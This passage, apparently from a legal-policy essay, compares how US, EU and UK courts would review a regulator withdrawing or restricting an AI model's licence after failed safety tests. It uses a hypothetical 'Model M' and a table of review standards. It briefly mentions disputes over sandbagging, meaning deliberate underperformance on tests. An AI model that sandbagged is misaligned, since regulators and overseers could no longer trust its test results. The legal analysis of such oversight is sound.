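Suppose a British regulator refuses to renew Model M's licence after the model succeeds in 58 of 100 test runs. The developer then retrains the model, and an independent laboratory counts 12 successes. A judge on judicial review would look at the first result, but a judge hearing a full appeal could consider the second and might grant a six-month licence on condition that the laboratory repeats the test every month.

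That outcome seems sensible for a danger that developers can fix, and it gives them a strong reason to fix it. But a company may put off repairs until it has lost its licence, knowing that the court will judge it on its latest behaviour. TfL's two decisions were both sound when it made them, but it lost both appeals. A magistrate who can assess a minicab company's management may struggle with a dispute over sandbagging, so an appeal about Model M would need a specialist tribunal. If an appeal kept the licence in force automatically, as Uber's did, the regulator would also need an emergency power like the one in US aviation law.

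### The three systems compared

The table assumes that a regulator has withdrawn or restricted a model after a failed test, or has fined its developer. In Britain, Parliament would choose between judicial review and a full appeal when it wrote the statute, and its choice for fines has varied by industry. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a tribunal reviews the communications regulator's fines on judicial review principles, while in competition cases another tribunal can set the amount itself.

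| Question | United States | European Union | UK, judicial review | UK, full appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The court upholds a finding that a reasonable person could have made on the record | The court checks that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, but defers on technical conclusions | The court corrects clear and important mistakes only | The court decides afresh and can consider later evidence |
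| Choice of penalty | Mostly for the agency, if the statute allows the penalty and the agency explains it | The measure must be proportionate, with some leeway in technical fields | The choice must be rational, and also proportionate if the licence is a possession | The court can choose for itself, including a short conditional licence |
| Fines | The agency may need a jury's verdict before it can collect | No jury; the court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | No jury; the court or tribunal can cancel an unlawful fine | No jury; the tribunal can set its own amount |
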